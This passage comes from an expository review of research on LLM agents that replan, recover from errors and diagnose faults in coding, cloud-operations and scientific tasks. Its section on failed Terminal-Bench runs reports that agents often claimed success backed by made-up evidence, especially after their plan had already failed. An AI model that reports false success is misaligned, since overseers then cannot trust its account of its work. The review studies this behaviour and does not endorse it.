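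In these experiments, the agent relied on code it had written in advance to detect changes in the environment. An agent that reads its own results while it works may notice more. When the researchers gave Codex unlabelled AppWorld records and asked whether the environment had changed, it said yes for all 24 failing days and no for all 16 unchanged ones. But agents are seldom asked this directly while they work.

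### Looking again and thinking again

An agent that stops to reconsider can get a new observation or rethink what it already has. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, compared the two using Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. A quarter of the way through a run, they left the agent's latest observation unchanged, replaced it with one from one or two actions earlier, or removed its content. They later split the run into two copies from the same point. In one copy the agent carried on as before, and in the other it first refreshed, meaning it looked at its surroundings again. A rescue is a task that succeeds only with the refresh, and a harm is one that succeeds only without it.

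On 106 tasks, refreshing rescued 17 and harmed 10 when the observation was two actions out of date, a net gain of 6.6 percentage points. When the observation was accurate, refreshing rescued 2 and harmed 6, a net loss of 3.8 points. Neither net effect differed clearly from zero. Harms are the counterpart of the corruption rate for revised answers. With outdated observations, refreshing changed the outcome of a quarter of the tasks, but the rescues and harms partly offset each other.

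The researchers also tested replanning on a separate set of 67 tasks. When replanning, the agent reconsidered its next actions using only what was already in its trace. In a third option, the agent looked again but the scaffold hid what it saw. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with carrying on.

| Action | Accurate observation, acting at once | Outdated observation, acting four steps later |
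|---|---|---|
| Look again and see the result | −9.0 | +13.4 |
| Look again with the result hidden | −6.0 | +10.4 |
| Replan from the existing trace | −14.9 | +1.5 |

Replanning hardly helped when the observation was outdated, and it hurt most when nothing was wrong, with a net loss of ten out of 67 tasks. Xiao and colleagues report only the net effect, not how many tasks replanning rescued and how many it harmed. The columns differ in timing as well as in the observation, so the fairest comparisons are within a column.

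A lack of new information may be only part of the reason why replanning did worse, because looking again helped almost as much when the agent could not see the result. With outdated observations, the full refresh produced ten rescues and one harm, and the version with the hidden result produced nine rescues and two harms. Eight of the rescues were the same in both. Perhaps the extra action was enough to break a pattern of repetition, or the agent got what it needed from later observations.

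Outdated observations lowered the agent's success rate more than missing ones. On 75 other tasks with no recovery step, the agent succeeded 81% of the time with accurate observations, 72% when one observation's content was missing, and 60% when one observation was two actions out of date. This may be because an agent can see that an observation is missing, while an outdated one looks normal.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a small program to decide when to refresh. It uses signs such as repeated actions to estimate whether the observation is faulty and how likely the task is to succeed with and without a refresh. Over 300 runs of those 75 tasks, it rescued 11 runs and harmed 2, raising success from 70.3% to 73.3%. It never interrupted a run with accurate observations. A simpler program that refreshed about as often, whenever the observation looked suspicious, rescued 6 runs and harmed none.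 The one-percentage-point difference between the programs is too small to show which is better.

### Whether the new plan is better

A new plan can work better even if it is less like a human's. In the web-agent study, GPT-5 nano could replan once on each of 104 tasks on live websites. Before replanning, 60.6% of the steps in the human plans had an exact counterpart in the model's plan, and afterwards 56.1% did. For plans written in PDDL, a formal planning language, the share fell from 67.7% to 59.0%. Yet the agent completed more subgoals and more tasks after replanning. The researchers attribute this to the agent having explored the site by then, so that its new plan contained steps it could carry out.

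The scoring may explain some of the drop in similarity. The model was instructed to leave out completed steps when replanning if it could salvage the old plan, so a good continuation might lack steps that the full human plan contains. The share of human steps missing from the formal plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. It did not rise for plans in ordinary language (4.2% before and 4.0% after), though these also became less similar to the human plans.

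The rise in task success may not be due to replanning, because the study didn't compare replanning with a second attempt at the old plan. In Verma's coding experiments, a fresh attempt with no feedback accounted for most or all of the gain. The success rates are also less certain because GPT-5 nano judged its own runs, although the researchers agreed with 43 of the 50 verdicts they checked. Replanning cannot fix most of the agent's failures. Even with a human plan, the agent completed only 36.4% of tasks, because it often failed to turn correct steps into the right clicks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was worst at carrying out steps, gained very little from replanning.

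How often an agent has to replan also depends on how far ahead it commits. Huang, Cao and colleagues tested this in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026), using 100 mazes of nine rooms each. The models knew which room held a coin, but not how the rooms were connected. A conservative agent planned only as far as it had seen. An aggressive agent guessed the missing connections, planned a full route to the coin and replanned when a move failed. In some runs, the aggressive agent also received accurate statistics, such as that one room lay directly west of another in 83% of the mazes. The table gives the average number of failed attempts per maze, then the average number of model calls.

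| Model | Conservative | Aggressive | Aggressive with statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | 0.03 / 4.23 | 3.10 / 4.09 | 1.47 / 2.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 / 4.43 | 2.69 / 3.68 | 1.51 / 2.51 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 / 4.45 | 2.61 / 3.61 | 1.62 / 2.62 |

All the agents in the table reached the coin in at least 99 of the 100 mazes, so replanning nearly always corrected their wrong guesses. Without the statistics, guessing saved less than one call per maze and led to about three failed attempts. With the statistics, the aggressive agents made about 40% fewer calls than the conservative ones but still failed about 1.5 times per maze. As a compromise, some agents began by guessing and became conservative after a set number of failures. They made 2.7 to 3.0 calls per maze, with about one failed attempt.

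A failed attempt in this maze does little harm, because the agent stays where it is and reads an error message, but a failed attempt to fix a live shop could cause an outage. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend the conservative approach where failures are harmful or hard to reverse.

Some wrong guesses persisted after replanning. In another version of the test, the model wrote a formal description of the maze and a separate program found the route. When Gemini 3 Flash had the statistics, the number of failed attempts that contradicted a connection it already knew rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per maze. In some cases, the model put back a likely connection after observing that the connection did not exist. Its total failures still fell from 2.89 to 2.11 because the statistics were accurate. The researchers did not test misleading statistics.

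The aggressive agents also carried on after the first sign of error. In 20% of their planning rounds, a move took them to a different room from the one in the plan. The software continued with the remaining moves because only an impossible move triggered replanning. Nearly all of these rounds ended in a failed move.

### What replanning costs when the plan was right

The household experiment gives a rough idea of how often something must be wrong for automatic recovery to pay. Across the 106 tasks, refreshing gained a net seven with outdated observations and lost a net four with accurate ones. If s is the share of occasions on which the observation is outdated, always refreshing helps only if

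7s > 4(1 − s),

which means that s must exceed 4/11, or about 36%. Replanning from the existing trace gained one task and lost ten, so s would have to exceed 10/11, or about 91%. The counts are small and the two replanning tests differed in timing, so these thresholds are only illustrative. Still, an agent that replans at every step will usually be replanning when nothing is wrong.

A repair can also damage something that worked before. In an earlier round of the AppWorld study, Cao and colleagues tested the repaired programs under the original conditions. One of the 58 programs that Codex repaired fell below half of its former performance, compared with 14 of the 64 that Qwen3.8-27B repaired. Such damage matters if the change that prompted the repair was temporary, like the brief network fault that started the shop's trouble.

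Changing a plan can also cause problems for people who rely on it. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to revise a travel itinerary that a customer has already accepted, after a disruption such as a cancelled flight. Tewari reports that full replanning changed six to nine items in the itinerary, while repair changed one or two, and that no method was best in every setting. A cancelled flight may leave most of the trip intact, so a local repair often makes sense there, unlike with the missing index.

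*Learning When to Plan* (2025) proposes that an agent should make a new plan only when the expected improvement over the current one exceeds

C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise.

Generating a new plan takes computation and makes the agent wait, and changing plans too often can make its behavior erratic. The expected improvement from replanning is hard to know in advance, but it tends to be larger after a surprising observation.

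*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tests an agent that replans when it detects a contradiction between its beliefs about its partner and what the partner does. In one setting, the agent replanned twice per episode and scored 1,533. With three other triggers, including a fixed schedule and a language model that judged when to replan, it replanned 43 to 169 times per episode and scored 1,480 to 1,510. Some of these triggers scored higher than the contradiction trigger in other settings, but none did so consistently.

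## Records of coding and cloud-operations agents at work

In the replanning experiments, researchers chose what would go wrong and when. Agents on long tasks make their own mistakes, and records of their runs show how often they notice them and what they do next. Because these records have no comparison runs, they mostly show which behaviours are correlated with failure.

### Where failed runs go wrong

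*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, such as publishing a website from a code repository. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted the same 89 tasks in three scaffolds. Of the runs, 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed.

The researchers marked three points in each failed run: the decisive error, which they judged to have determined the failure; lock-in, after which the agent never got back on course; and the first visible sign, the first output showing that something was wrong. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16.

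Within individual runs, the median time from decisive error to lock-in was one step, so the gaps between the medians above do not describe a typical run. In 39% of cases, the decisive error left no time for recovery. The median for visible signs also excludes runs that never produced one.

All three labels depend on hindsight, because the annotators knew that the run had failed and looked back for the cause. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked each failed run. The two agreed closely, but both had seen the same draft, which would tend to make their labels more similar.

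These errors are much harder to spot as they happen. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening parts of 600 runs, half of which failed, and judged whether each had already passed lock-in. It caught 18.2% of the cases past lock-in when it knew only the task's name, and 28.8% when it also knew the requirements. About 82% of its warnings were correct, but it warned of fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in.

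The most common decisive error, at 30.7%, was acting on a false premise, an unverified assumption about the task or its environment. Gaps in knowledge accounted for 24.0% and neglected requirements for 14.9%. Misreading a command's output accounted for only 4.4%, and carrying on despite contrary evidence for 4.1%. The decisive error was therefore more often a failure to test a hypothesis than a dismissal of a test result.

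### A command that printed nothing

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository, a folder in which the program git tracks changes. At step 2 it used one command to search for the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, and the agent took this to mean the command had worked, but the agent was still in its starting folder. The search had probably found nothing, in which case the command moves to the current folder without an error.

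A successful move to the repository would have printed nothing either, so the lack of output was little evidence for the agent's hypothesis. A command that prints the current folder would have shown whether the agent was in the repository.

At step 6, GPT-5 ran git commands to get the name of the current branch and then create a new one. Zhao and colleagues show no output for either command, which is strange because git normally confirms a new branch inside a repository and prints an error outside one. If the agent had predicted what git should print, the missing output would have given it a reason to stop and check. Instead, it built the whole site in the wrong folder over the next 16 steps. When it tried to record its work at step 23, git returned an error saying that the folder was not a repository.

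Zhao and colleagues place lock-in at step 6 because the agent never revisited its assumption after that. The agent could still have repaired the mistake at step 23 by finding or creating the repository and moving the finished pages into it. They acknowledge that lock-in describes what an agent did and doesn't mean that it could no longer recover.

In another case, Gemini had to create a shared folder in a system directory. It tried to use "sudo", a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got an error saying that sudo could not be found. The agent suspected that it lacked permission to create the folder. It then ran a command that would create the folder without sudo and, only if that worked, use sudo to create a user group. The same error came back, which meant that the first part had worked. This refuted the agent's hypothesis, but the agent read the error as confirmation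 and eventually built the folder in its home directory.

### Repairing the wrong cause

After lock-in, agents rarely stopped at once. Zhao and colleagues classified each failed run by what the agent mainly did from then on:

| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
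| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Reports success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

In a quarter of the failed runs, the agent noticed that something was wrong but misdiagnosed it and repaired the wrong problem. These runs account for 39% of the steps that Zhao and colleagues call wasted. An agent that builds one index after another for the slow web shop would belong in this group. The steps count as wasted only in hindsight, because a run with a long repair that eventually worked would have counted as a success.

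Agents made up evidence in 26% of failed runs, more than the table suggests, often alongside another main activity. In 84% of those runs, they began doing so at or after lock-in. An agent's own report of success is therefore least reliable when its plan has already failed.

### Runs that recovered

In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. If every failed run also contained an error, then about 1,617 runs had errors, and the agent succeeded in about 433 of them, or 27%. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts.

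Successful and failed runs produced visible error signals at similar rates, 74% and 72%. The agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. The 92% figure presumably covers only runs that had a signal. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends more on whether the agent acts on an error than on whether the error is visible.

The counting method exaggerates this difference. In a failed run, a response counted only if it came before lock-in, and the first visible sign of the error often appeared after it. A successful run has no lock-in, so a response at any point counted. Agents that recover from an error have also usually responded to some sign of it. The two percentages therefore do not show how many failed runs a quicker response would have saved. The controlled experiments on feedback are better evidence that models fail to use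 correct information.

Zhao and colleagues also recommend limiting the number of steps an agent spends on a repair, because failed repairs last longer. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks and found that every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when different agents attempted the same task, those that succeeded took more steps on average (44.0) than those that failed (39.6). Hard tasks lead to both long runs and failures, which can make length look like a cause of failure. A strict limit could therefore cut off some repairs that would have worked.

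Agents that work through a screen also correct many of their own errors. In the traces collected by Duan and colleagues, agents recovered unaided from 659 of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks (54.8%) and from 66 of 201 in web tasks (32.8%). The two rates are not directly comparable because the desktop agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, while the web agent ran on GPT-5 in a different scaffold. The web records also lacked screenshots, so the annotators may have missed some recoveries.

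Recovery from these errors took a median of two steps on the desktop and three on the web, though the slowest recovery took 78. On desktop tasks where all three models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%.

Agents that recovered from only some of the errors in a task were no more likely to complete it than agents that recovered from none. They completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. Task difficulty probably explains part of the higher rate after full recovery, since errors in easier tasks are easier to correct. The results still fit the idea that one uncorrected error is often enough to make a task fail.

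The Wink system monitors coding agents for departures from the request, faulty reasoning and failed tool calls, then gives the agent corrective guidance. If agents fix about half of their errors unaided, some of that guidance will be unnecessary. Duan and colleagues adapted Wink's analysis to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover by itself. On a measure where random guessing would score about 50%, the adapted analysis scored 66% for each of the two Claude models and 42% for Kimi K2.5. A predictor that Duan and colleagues trained for this purpose scored 73% to 74%. The agents received no guidance in this test, so it does not show how well Wink's corrections work.

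### Wrong diagnoses that pass the agent's own tests

A coding agent can notice a fault, repair it, test the repair and still be wrong about the cause. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, even though the reference repair for each changed at most ten lines in one file. The best-performing agents found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in ten. Their repairs ran and passed the agents' own tests, but failed the benchmark's tests. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute the failure in ten of the tasks to a misjudgement about where the repair belonged or how much it should cover, with the agent often treating a symptom instead of the cause.

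One of these tasks concerns matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. On some high-resolution screens, matplotlib deliberately doubles a chart's resolution for display. Saving a chart mistakenly stored the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time someone saved and reopened it, from 200 to 400 to 800. The three-line reference fix restores the original value before saving. The best agent worked for 61 steps and edited four files to stop matplotlib from doubling the resolution at all.

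The agent had found one of the real causes, but not the one it should have changed. A test based on the same diagnosis would check whether the resolution still doubles, and the repair would pass because it rests on that diagnosis too. A better test would check what the saved file contains while leaving the display as it is.

These 12 tasks are not typical, because choosing tasks that every agent failed also tends to select those whose hidden tests require something the bug report does not mention. On average, the repair had to make 2.4 failing tests pass in these tasks, compared with 1.2 in similar tasks that every agent solved. In one case, the agent seems to have followed a repair suggested in the bug report, while the reference solution redesigned the code. Some of the failures may therefore be due more to the tests than to the agents' diagnoses.

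The same pattern appears in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* by Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in which three agents tried to repair a fault in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django was returning an unexpected type of value for fields with a fixed list of choices. The agent OpenHands reproduced the fault but took it for a problem with database fields. Reproducing the fault confirmed that it existed but did not test this explanation. OpenHands made increasingly complicated changes to how Django queries and checks data, and never found the cause. Another agent, Prometheus, traced the fault to the way Django represents a choice and repaired it there. Across the agents and the two sets of tasks in the study, 72% to 81% of failed repairs still changed the right files.

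### From a wrong claim to a faulty repair

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, checked individual statements in agents' reasoning to find where mistakes begin. They ran four open-weight models, two from DeepSeek and two from the Qwen family, on 100 programming tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna extracted 76,537 claims about the tasks from the reasoning, and an agent built on the same model looked for evidence for or against each one. People then checked a sample of the claims the agent had rejected. The researchers estimate that at least 9.6% of all claims were wrong. The agent rejected 5.5% of claims about what the task required, 13.5% about how the existing code behaved, and 14.7% about how a repair would work.

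Most wrong claims did no harm, and 96.7% of the successful runs contained at least one. Sometimes the repair did not depend on the wrong claim, and sometimes later evidence corrected the claim. For example, Qwen3.8-27B assumed that a function for comparing software versions would treat 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, but dropped the assumption after one of its own checks failed.

Wang and colleagues traced the faulty repairs in 127 of the 188 runs that failed the benchmark's tests to one or more wrong claims by the agent. Only about one in 26 of all the wrong claims in the failed runs led directly to a faulty repair, so a list of everything an agent got wrong would be a poor guide to why it failed. In the other 61 runs, they found no wrong claim that led directly to the fault. In some of these, the agent had reasoned correctly but made a mistake when editing the code.

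One harmful claim came from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had to reserve certain tags in the forum software NodeBB for privileged users. It wrote "Probably exact" when considering whether capital letters should matter. NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could get round the restriction by typing a reserved tag in capitals. Reading the code that stores tags would have shown that the guess was wrong. The benchmark's tests would not have exposed the error because they did not cover this case.

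The researchers then replayed the failed runs to just before the agent submitted its repair, and sent the agent a message correcting one wrong claim. In 89.0% of these replays, the agent fixed the fault linked to the claim, usually with a small edit. The newer model in each family fixed the fault every time. Only 11.5% of the replays passed all the tests, because many repairs had other faults or the tests did not cover the one the agent had fixed.

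Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the wrong claims caused the faults, but it is stronger evidence that the agents could use a correction once they had it. The people who wrote the messages had already worked out how to repair each fault, and each message supplied a relevant fact. Wang and colleagues did not compare these messages with ones that pointed to the faulty code without correcting the claim, or that only asked the agent to check its work, so some of the improvement might have come from the agents rechecking their work.

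### Diagnosing faults in cloud services

Agents that diagnose online services face a problem like the one in the slow shop. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models in 48,000 runs. The models received alerts from 300 faults in two demonstration systems, each made up of many small services, and had to name the faulty component and the type of fault.

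GPT-5 labelled 3,073 of the traces for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. One kind, anchoring bias, is close to premature acceptance, since the model settles too early on one hypothesis and neglects the alternatives. Another was failure to revise a claim after contrary evidence. When either was present, the share of right answers was at least 15 percentage points lower, and a right answer was at least 45% less likely. These are correlations, and a hard fault could make both a poor hypothesis and a wrong answer more likely.

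Working in a loop did little to improve the diagnoses. On the easier system, Qwen3-32B, the best model overall, named the right component and fault type in its first hypothesis 31% of the time when it answered in a single pass, 29% in a ReAct loop, and 24% when it planned first and then carried out the plan. On the harder system, it scored between 2% and 4% with all three methods.

The experiment's design helps explain this. Every version of the agent received all the alerts at the start. The tools mainly let it look up details of the components and their connections, and the single-pass version already had a full map of the system. The loop therefore produced little new evidence that could correct a wrong first guess.

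In *Cloud-OpsBench* by Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), agents had to gather the evidence themselves. The researchers created 754 faults in two demonstration systems, an online shop and a larger train-ticket service. They recorded what the diagnostic tools returned, so eleven models could investigate identical copies of each fault by reading logs, settings and source code. They also listed the evidence needed to connect each fault's symptom to its cause, allowing for different routes.

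GPT-5 identified both the component and the type of fault in 68% of cases on each system. It was right without collecting all the necessary evidence in 33.1% of cases on the shop and 29.4% on the ticket service. The table, calculated from the reported shares, compares how often two of the models were right with and without complete evidence.

| Model and system | Right with complete evidence | Right with incomplete evidence |
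|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, online shop | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-5, ticket service | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B, online shop | 60% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B, ticket service | 54% | 6% |

Agents diagnosed faults correctly far more often when they had all the evidence, though part of the difference must arise because some faults are easier both to investigate and to diagnose. GPT-5 rarely misdiagnosed a fault once it had all the evidence, but it often stopped investigating before then. Qwen3-14B misdiagnosed at least 40% of faults even when it had all the evidence.

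The researchers examined 100 runs in which GPT-5 or one of two other models gave the right answer on incomplete evidence. In 73 of them, the agent had stopped at a log message that showed a symptom and had not traced it to the underlying setting or component. In another 22, the agent's evidence also fitted other explanations. In the other five, the agent had established the cause by a valid route that the researchers had not listed.

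Stopping at a symptom works in this benchmark because a distinctive error message often points to one fault, and the agent chooses from a list of permitted answers. It is riskier when several causes produce the same symptom, as in the slow shop. The hardest faults on the ticket service slowed things down while every component still looked healthy. GPT-5 diagnosed 88% of the easy faults there and 89% of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones. The highest score on the hard faults among the eleven models was 29%.

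### What newer models still miss

Many of these records come from models that have since been replaced, and from benchmarks, where each task has a known answer and no colleague corrects the agent. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also used benchmark tasks, but tested 15 newer agents, including ones built on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6. Each of the 200 tasks contained a real bug in a different web application. The agent was told only which part of the application to examine, and had to find the bug before repairing it.

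The best agent passed 59.0% of the tasks. On average, agents reached the faulty feature in 75.4% of runs, identified the faulty behaviour in 50.0%, found its cause in 43.8%, and repaired the bug in 41.0%. Agents that identified the faulty behaviour therefore found its cause about 88% of the time. When five of the agents were given a description of the bug, each passed at least 96% of the tasks.

These agents therefore had much more trouble noticing the problem than diagnosing or repairing it. The proportions may differ for other bugs, because Yao and colleagues chose ones that are hard to find but obvious once seen. Some diagnoses were still wrong. In one task, Qwen 3.8 Flash reproduced a failure to merge two author records and blamed a case-sensitive search, when the real cause was a duplicate entry.

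An agent can also dismiss a problem it has seen because of an existing test. In the project-planning tool Focalboard, a board that one user shared with another did not appear in the second user's sidebar. Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 recognised this as a bug and fixed it, while GPT-6 Astra saw the empty sidebar and moved on without comment. Claude Opus 5 also saw it, but judged it to be intended because the expected results in the project's tests did not include a change to the sidebar. Those tests reflected how the developers expected the code to behave, so they were not evidence of what a user needed.

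Every agent had a web browser, but agents rarely used it to try out the application, the most direct test available, unless told to. When Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to test in the browser, GPT-5.6 Luna used it in only 2 of the 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 in 6. With the instruction, both used it in every task, and GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 42.0% of tasks instead of 39.5%, and GLM 5.3 in 43.5% instead of 31.5%.

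## Records of research agents at work

The coding and cloud benchmarks had known answers. A research agent often works on an open question with no tests to run at the end, so it has to judge whether its evidence supports its conclusion. In the records, some agents keep a hypothesis that the evidence contradicts, and others drop a promising one after a weak test.

### Turning traces into graphs

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, each in two scaffolds, ReAct and structured tool calling. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as one text, while in structured tool calling it sends its calls in a separate fixed format.

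Four of the domains mainly involve carrying out a procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. A fifth, planning how to make a molecule, involves searching through many possible routes. In the other three, the agent has to infer the structure of a molecule, the ions dissolved in a sample, or the layout of an electrical circuit. The ion task comes closest to the loop of hypothesis and test. The agent adds chemicals to a limited amount of sample and watches for colour changes and solids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the ReAct scaffold scored 0.60 out of 1 with three to five candidate ions and 0.28 with 15 or more.

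To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn a sample of the ReAct traces into graphs. The model labelled steps with types such as hypothesis, test, evidence or update, then linked related steps, such as a result to the claim it contradicted. The researchers searched the graphs for predefined patterns, such as untested claims (hypotheses with no linked test) and evidence not taken up (results the agent never used afterwards).

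| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| Never updates a belief | 71% |
| Leaves evidence unused | 68% |
| Forms a hypothesis from evidence | 65% |
| States a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| Revises a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| Brings several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

In one trace, an agent proposed a structure for an unknown molecule and predicted its spectrum. The predicted spectrum had a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. The agent noted the discrepancy and submitted the structure anyway. In another trace, a simulation failed because the agent had given the program the name of a folder instead of a file. The agent blamed the heating rate and revised none of its six hypotheses over three error messages.

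### What the percentages measure

The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which the first hypothesis was right and the agent had nothing to revise, so it does not measure how often agents correct a wrong first hypothesis. Traces with a right first hypothesis can also count among the 71% that never update a belief. The 68% is a share of traces rather than of evidence, so a long trace can count toward it because of one unused result.

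Some unused results are harmless. The labelling rules count every tool result as evidence, including routine output that needs no response. This may be why unused evidence was most common in the procedural domains, at 82% of traces, compared with 66% in synthesis planning and 60% in the three domains with something hidden. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents do not adapt their reasoning to the task, but judging by these figures, they seem to adapt a little.

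The exact rates are also in doubt, because the paper's appendix gives different ones. In the appendix, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o each left evidence unused in 88% of traces. They revised a belief after a refutation in only 4% and 1% of traces, respectively, and held fixed beliefs throughout in 47% and 67%. The researchers describe the sample as balanced across models. If all three models contributed equally, the overall figures would require GPT-OSS-120B to have revised a belief after a refutation in 73% of its traces and never changed a belief in 99%, and both cannot be true. The two sets of figures must therefore rest on different samples or definitions. Revision after a refutation was uncommon in both sets, but it occurred in about a quarter of traces in one and almost never in the other.

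The labels are also weak because Claude Sonnet 4.5, which assigned them, was one of the models under test and was told to leave out any step the text did not state. An agent that dropped a hypothesis without saying so would appear never to have updated, and the traces collected by Duan and colleagues include many such recoveries. Two people checked the labels on 25 traces and agreed with the model 95.7% of the time, but they read the same text and could not see unwritten updates either.

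In a separate exercise, experts rather than a model labelled notable steps in 773 traces from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. They marked 1,465 steps at which an agent repeated tool calls without using new information, and 176 at which it recognised a dead end and changed its approach. The ratio exaggerates the problem, because one stuck agent can repeat itself many times while a change of approach takes one step. The counts still support the general finding that these agents often failed to act on what their tools returned.

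### Giving the agent part of a solution

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether a good start would help. They took tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time and started new runs with steps from an earlier run, either successful or failed. The scaffold replayed either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two, and it reran the tool calls so that the agent continued from a real situation. The agent had no indication that these steps came from another run.

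In procedural tasks, such as training a program to predict the properties of materials, giving the agent just one or two successful steps raised its success rate. In tasks on molecular structure, ion identification and synthesis planning, early steps did not help, and the success rate rose only when the agent received nearly the whole solution.

The early steps may have helped little because they were routine. Most chemists would begin an ion analysis with the same few tests, and so might an agent that later fails. The difficulty comes later, in choosing a test that separates the remaining candidates and drawing the right conclusion from it. A nearly complete run already includes this work, and may imply the answer without stating it. The experiment therefore shows that a good start is not enough, but it does not identify which later step the agents were missing.

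Steps from failed runs had the opposite effect. When an agent inherited nearly all of a failed run, its success rate fell to 12% or less on the molecule and ion tasks but stayed at 40% or more on material property prediction. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the fall to anchoring on the earlier wrong reasoning, which fits the coding experiments in which seeing a failed program led models to write a similar one. On the ion task, a shortage of sample may also have contributed. Replaying the failed run repeated its experiments and used up some of the limited sample, so an agent that recognised the error might not have had enough left to correct it.

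### Reasoning ability and the choice of scaffold

The study's best-known result is a comparison between the model and the scaffold. The researchers first gave each model separate sets of questions on the knowledge and the reasoning that each domain requires. They estimated the model's ability θ from its answers, using the formula

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the difficulty of a question and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The researchers then used these abilities, along with the task, the scaffold and the length of the tool descriptions, to predict how often agents succeeded.

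Estimated reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that this prediction explained, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the choice between the two scaffolds for 1.5%. The paper's abstract attributes the 41.4% to the base model as a whole, but that figure covers only reasoning ability. The appendix gives 45.2% for reasoning and knowledge together. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that shares two authors with the study, describes the 41.4% correctly.

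Some of the effects behind the 1.5% average are large. Each cell in the table gives the average score with ReAct, then with structured tool calling.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a model of a surface | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 |
| Predicting material properties | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 0.53 | 0.00 / 0.80 |
| Planning a simple synthesis | 0.85 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.05 / 0.78 |
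| Identifying ions, few candidates | 0.60 / 0.56 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.16 / 0.16 |
| Identifying ions, middle level | 0.46 / 0.22 | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| Identifying ions, many candidates | 0.28 / 0.22 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.02 |

GPT-OSS-120B went from complete failure to a perfect score on the first task when the scaffold changed, perhaps because it had trouble with ReAct's text format. The statistical model includes one scaffold effect for all three models, so it cannot represent a scaffold that helps one model and harms another. On the ion task, which most requires the agent to test and revise hypotheses, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B did badly with both scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about the same with both scaffolds at the easiest level, but twice as high with ReAct at the middle level.

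Ríos-García and colleagues' comparison is too narrow to establish their conclusion that better scaffolds alone cannot repair the reasoning failures. The two scaffolds differ mainly in how the model writes its tool calls, and neither makes the agent state a prediction or test a hypothesis before answering. Scaffolds that force agents to update their beliefs need to be tested separately. The share attributed to reasoning ability also depends on which models the researchers chose, and would have been smaller with three models of similar strength.

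### Hypotheses dropped after weak tests

The tasks in that study had correct answers, and its models are no longer current. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, two research questions that human researchers had just answered in unpublished papers. The first was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The second was how to detect when the data given to a model for tabular data has changed in character since the model was trained. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and further credit for experiments. For each question, one of the human paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as if for a leading conference.

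Both rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had handled the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. The authors also found its initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but problems arose when the agent tested them.

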